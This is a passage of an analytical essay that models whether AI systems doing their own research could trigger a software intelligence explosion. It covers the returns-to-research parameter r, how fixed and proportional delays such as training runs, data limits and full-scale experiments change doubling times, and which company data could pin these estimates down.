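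Anthropic could also answer part of the question from its own records. It already tracks how efficiently its models use data and credits progress to individual staff, so it could presumably credit Claude too. It could publish how many examples each new model needs to reach a given standard in an unfamiliar skill, and what share of any improvement came from Claude's ideas, without revealing the ideas. If the number of examples fell by half in a year and Claude's ideas accounted for most of the improvement, it would be hard to argue that AI systems must learn better before they can improve learning.

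## How slow learning would change the speed of an explosion

A doubling in the pace of progress, which METR thinks has happened at Anthropic, could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain from a useful tool, depending on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than research gets harder. Economists' models of this process help to show what slow learning would do. Some delays would slow an explosion without stopping it, while others would limit its top speed.

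### The growth model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Their discoveries make the software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, who make more discoveries. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so new ideas get harder to find.

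Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The work triples each time but the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

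Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers can write in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together would take eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but progress could go a long way first.

The returns to research, r, put this into one number: how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A gain in ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as running twice as many copies. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, and the workforce is twice as large, so

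time for the next doubling = time for this one × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so progress keeps a steady pace. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1 and takes longer if r is below 1.

Forethought illustrates this with an example in which the first doubling takes one month. If r is 3, each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the whole series takes less than three months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so there is no explosion, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

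### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the growing difficulty of research as one reason to doubt that an explosion will happen. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law held over that period only because companies put far more money and people into the research.

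The fall was spread over about 21 doublings, so each took only about 14% more effort than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Forethought cites estimates of 5 to 7 for computer hardware. If better chips had also done the research, as AI software might, Moore's law would have accelerated sharply. The model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so showing that they do isn't enough to rule out an explosion. Each doubling would have to take more than twice the effort of the last.

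Thorstad's warning that rapid growth often doesn't last is harder to dismiss. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that it reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect population to level off at around 11 billion. Similarly, r could be well above 1 when an explosion begins and fall below 1 soon afterwards.

Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. But it sees no reason why that limit should be just above human ability. It points to the same gap that Greenblatt did, between the computation in a training run and in a human brain, as a sign that software could still improve a great deal. On this argument, the inefficiency of machine learning makes a long explosion more likely, provided the loop can start, because more doublings remain when today's methods are further from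 the best possible ones.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can already estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For example, the efficiency of a typical algorithm for large problems has risen by about 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Forethought considers this figure especially unreliable and gives more weight to narrower studies by Epoch AI.

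| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these estimates measure savings in computation, but the one for reinforcement learning measures sample efficiency. It implies that each doubling of research effort cut the data needed to about a third, which gives some hope that automated researchers will find better learning methods. But Forethought's evidence on progress in this field comes from Atari games, and nobody has shown that language models' learning has improved at a similar rate.

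Forethought adjusts the estimates of r upwards for two reasons. Better training combines with other improvements, such as better software around the model, which might double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly leave out, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and automated researchers in this scenario would not. The final range includes the threshold of 1, so it leaves open whether there would be an explosion, and fairly small corrections to r could change the answer.

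### Two kinds of delay

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. This corresponds to an r of about 2.1, near the top of Forethought's range. All the doublings together take

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If slow learning makes every doubling take 50% longer, the first takes 18 months and the next takes 12.6. Each doubling still takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, so the explosion accelerates in the same way, but the total time rises to 60 months.

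A fixed delay works differently because it does not shrink as the research gets faster. For example, the new system might need three months after each doubling to learn what it has to know, however good the software has become.

| Months taken | No delay | Every step 50% longer | Three extra months per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Second doubling | 8.4 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
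| Fifth doubling | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| First ten together | 39 | 58 | 69 |
| All doublings | 40 | 60 | no finite total |

With the fixed delay, growth can never be faster than one doubling every three months. The fixed delay still looks like the milder problem at the start, when it adds three months and the proportional delay adds six. Progress also speeds up for several years in both cases, so someone watching the first two or three doublings could easily conclude that an explosion was under way, even with the fixed delay.

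Even with that limit, software could improve 16-fold a year, which is faster than most estimates of its progress today. So a fixed delay can rule out an explosion in the strict sense and still leave people very little time to adjust.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a more general model. He calls the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, a small extra gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in later systems. But each gain has to pass through a development cycle before it helps. If a cycle takes six months, the extra gain can grow at most fourfold a year when the number is 2, and at most 21% a year when it is 1.1, however much research a company does.

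The strength of the feedback matters as much as the delay. Burtsev's main scenarios all have a six-month delay, but the time from general AI to superintelligence ranges from 53 years to less than six months. The scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the feedback well enough to choose between them.

### Whether data problems are a constant handicap

In its essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that data problems cause the first kind of delay, because the paradigm tax will be about the same for every new technique and data above the human-quality ceiling will be about equally hard to make at every stage. Someone who expected each step to be shorter than the last should still expect that if every step takes 50% longer.

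The conclusion follows if the handicap really is constant. Suppose AI systems have to write training material about each new technique, and the first batch takes a month. If every technique needs the same amount of material and the systems' efficiency doubles each time, the next batch takes two weeks and the one after takes one. The delay then shrinks even faster than the research time in the example. If each technique needs 1.4 times as much material as the last, each delay is 1.4/2 = 0.7 times the previous one, which matches the rate at which the research time shrinks. The problem can therefore get somewhat worse with each technique without changing the outcome.

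A handicap that grows with each doubling can prevent the explosion. Suppose it multiplies the time by 1.5 for the first doubling, 1.5² for the second and 1.5³ for the third, because the new ideas are increasingly far from anything in the original data. Each doubling then takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, so the steps take 18, 18.9 and 19.8 months. Forethought has good reasons to expect data to be harder to make above human level, but it is much less clear that the extra difficulty will stay the same as AI moves further from what people know.

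Relying on human experts is also a problem for the claim, because people don't work twice as fast when software becomes twice as efficient. If an expert has to spend two weeks checking the material for each new technique, that delay stays fixed until AI systems can do the checking.

### Training runs

Training a leading model can take months, and if every generation of AI researchers needs a new training run, each round of improvement would take at least as long as the run. Companies partly choose how long a run lasts, balancing the benefit of finishing early against the benefit of a more capable model. During an explosion, a model would soon be out of date, so they would have more reason to finish early.

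Forethought gives the example of a two-month training run and a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency. A company could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. It could also improve its systems between runs by giving them better tools or training them briefly on particular skills.

Forethought suggests that it would be enough for each run to be somewhat shorter than the last, but this isn't quite right, because runs of 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 months and so on keep getting shorter without ever falling below two months. Cutting each run by the same percentage would bring training time towards zero, and the percentage could be small. If the three-month delay in the example shrank by 10% with every doubling, the delays would add 30 months in total, and the explosion would take 70 months instead of 40.

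Shorter runs also leave less of the improvement for making the model more capable. In the 30-fold example, about a third of it (measured in doublings) goes into saving time. If all progress came through training, r would fall by about a third. An r of 2.1 would become 1.4, which is still enough for an explosion, but an r of 1.4 would become a little over 0.9, which is not enough.

Better learning methods could shorten training runs. A method that needed a tenth of the data would finish in a tenth of the time if the model and the computation per example stayed the same. But some of the known ways to save data, such as repeating it many times or averaging several models, take more computation, so they would help a company that was short of data without making its training runs any shorter.

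### Experiments and practice

Part of the delay caused by experiments shrinks in proportion to gains in training efficiency. When training becomes twice as efficient, researchers can repeat an earlier experiment on half as many chips. Forethought points out that if someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also substitute for large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

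Full-scale tests, however, don't get faster as software becomes more efficient. If training a company's best model takes all its chips for two months, then testing a new method at the same scale does too. Whitfill and Wu (2025) observe in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms don't increase the number of such tests a company can run, because they improve the experiment and the leading model equally. So experiments would keep getting faster if small ones reliably predicted results at full scale, but each important discovery would face a fixed delay if it needed a full-scale test. New learning methods may well need such tests, since some designs show their advantage only in large models.

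Practice in the real world is the clearest fixed delay. Better software doesn't shorten a clinical trial or a sales quarter, which is why Reed expects deployment to take so long. But how much this delay slows an explosion depends on how often AI systems need the practice. If they improve one another for 40 months and then need a year of practice in hospitals and factories, the process takes 52 months. If they needed a year after every doubling, the first ten doublings would take more than 13 years.

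AI research gets most of its feedback from computers, so slow learning would probably cause delays mainly at the end of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow capabilities that help AI systems find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research, so they could accelerate on their own. The researchers add that this gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover a very sample-efficient algorithm that learns after deployment, and broad capabilities would then catch up quickly.

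### How scale-dependent gains could halve r

The delays described so far leave r unchanged or reduce it only indirectly, but a direct reduction in r can slow an explosion much more. Part of past software progress came from algorithms that help only as companies use more compute, and that part would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed. Forethought suggests that progress might then be half as fast for the same research effort, which would halve r.

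In the worked example, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much effort as the last, and twice as many researchers do it in 0.7 times as long. If r is half as large, the same effort buys half as many doublings, so each one takes 1.4² = 1.96 times as much effort as the last. With twice as many researchers, it takes 0.98 times as long. The total becomes

12 / (1 − 0.98) = 600 months

That is 50 years instead of 40 months, even if the first doubling still takes a year. In theory the process still accelerates, but too slowly to be called an explosion. If r had started at 1.4, halving it would have stopped the acceleration.

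This explains how Davidson can be fairly unworried about data and still unsure whether an explosion would happen. But halving the 2025 range (0.5 to 2) again without further thought would be a mistake, because Forethought already mentioned scale-dependent algorithms when it lowered the range for fixed hardware.

An extreme version shows why the stock of chips could matter so much. Cunningham and colleagues consider a world where

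capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and compute) × compute

With 100 units each of compute and algorithm quality, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Automated researchers could make brilliant discoveries and get no benefit from them until new chips arrived.

The same authors also give a reason to expect better results. Companies may have found so many algorithms for large training runs because they expected their runs to grow and had little reason to look for anything else. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how much they would find, because no leading company has had to work with a fixed stock for long.

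### Whether research labour can replace compute

The simple model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A million AI researchers without compute to test their ideas might plan experiments more carefully, spot mistakes in advance and learn more from each result. An explosion remains possible if that makes up for the experiments they can't run. Otherwise, the extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

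Whitfill and Wu build this into the growth model:

rate of improvement = constant × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder, and λ is lower if researchers get in one another's way. Research effort combines labour and compute. In this notation, r = λ/(1 − φ). Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 1, so that r is 2. What happens next depends on how well labour can replace compute:

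- If it can do so easily, an explosion needs φ + λ to be above 1. Here the sum is 1.5, so there is one.
- In the middle case, where labour and compute contribute fixed shares, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal shares the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so progress keeps a steady pace.
- If labour is a poor substitute, compute limits the total effort, and an explosion needs φ alone to be above 1. Here it is 0.5, so progress slows down.

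Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is fairly implausible, because if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

To find out which case applies, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution measures that response, and a value above 1 means labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily. Their main estimate is 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher.

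Another version of the analysis assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Compute became cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. The estimate in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. So the same data support an explosion or rule one out, depending on whether large experiments are necessary.

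Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The second estimate is especially fragile because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments stayed the same.

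### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close today's systems are to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as acceleration that would continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or training compute. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be strengthening.

They take r to be about 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must increase effort by about 15%.

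Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower.

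The average may conceal a rising gain per point. Gains of about 4% a point for the first eight points and 14% for the last eight would also give roughly a fourfold gain, and the loop would then already be close to the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho's review for Epoch AI suggests, instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But if labour accounts for only half of research effort, a fourfold gain for researchers is a twofold gain in effort, or about 4% a point, which is too low whether software improves threefold or tenfold a year. The finding is a reasonable reading of poor data, but it could easily be wrong.

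Cunningham and colleagues report more direct evidence that AI's contribution runs out quickly. In a test they report, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If agents exhaust the easy ideas like this, running more of them will add little to research effort.

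The same paper also predicts that AI progress will come in spurts. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that part's compute to zero, the run still needs half as much compute as before, and progress then stops until someone improves the other part. AI systems will probably do best on work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. If they can't find better learning methods, the loop could speed up for a while and then stall.

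The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong, since the gap is between 9% and 15%.

Naam supports his doubts with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they completed 80% of the time would have taken a person about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than in earlier months. METR had estimated about three hours for Mythos Preview from its coding tests. The tasks are different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a good reason not to treat scores on coding tests as a measure of research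 ability.

It is weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop. A model that needs help every 15 minutes can still make a researcher much more productive, and AI seems to speed up research at Anthropic mainly in this way. Unreliable agents would be a much greater problem once people were no longer involved in the research.

Naam published in September 2026, as did Cunningham and colleagues, before METR reported its findings on Anthropic in November. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024. The newer evidence should raise estimates of how much AI adds to research. For example, if Anthropic's staff now get 12 times as much done, as their informal polls suggested, the gain over the same 16 points would be about 17% a point instead of 9%. But METR gives those polls very little weight, and the newest models probably score more than 16 points higher, which would make the gain per point smaller.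 A faster pace also doesn't show that r is above 1, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and a large increase in research labour would speed up progress for a time even if r were below 1.

### Data that would pin down r

AI companies already have much of the data researchers need to estimate r. When progress is fairly steady, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency rose fourfold in a year while effort doubled, efficiency doubled twice for one doubling of effort, so r would be 2. Outsiders can't estimate r reliably this way because companies have published little about their models' training compute since 2024.

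Researchers know even less about research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that help with research, and how fast each is growing. They found no public data on the third category, which may be changing fastest. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If researchers leave out that growth, they will underestimate effort and overestimate r.

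To learn whether labour can replace compute, a company could randomly give some research teams more people and others more chips, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though AI labour could replace some of the extra people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers, whose guesses would be better informed than anyone else's, how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

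None of this would show the value of r with a fixed stock of chips. To find out, companies would have to measure algorithmic progress separately for small, medium and large training runs. They could also give a team the same number of chips for two years, let it use as many AI researchers as those chips can run, and record how long each doubling of efficiency takes. If the first three doublings took twelve, nine and seven months, r would be above 1 for that team, at least so far. If the doubling time stopped falling at about the length of a training run, a fixed delay would be the more likely explanation.
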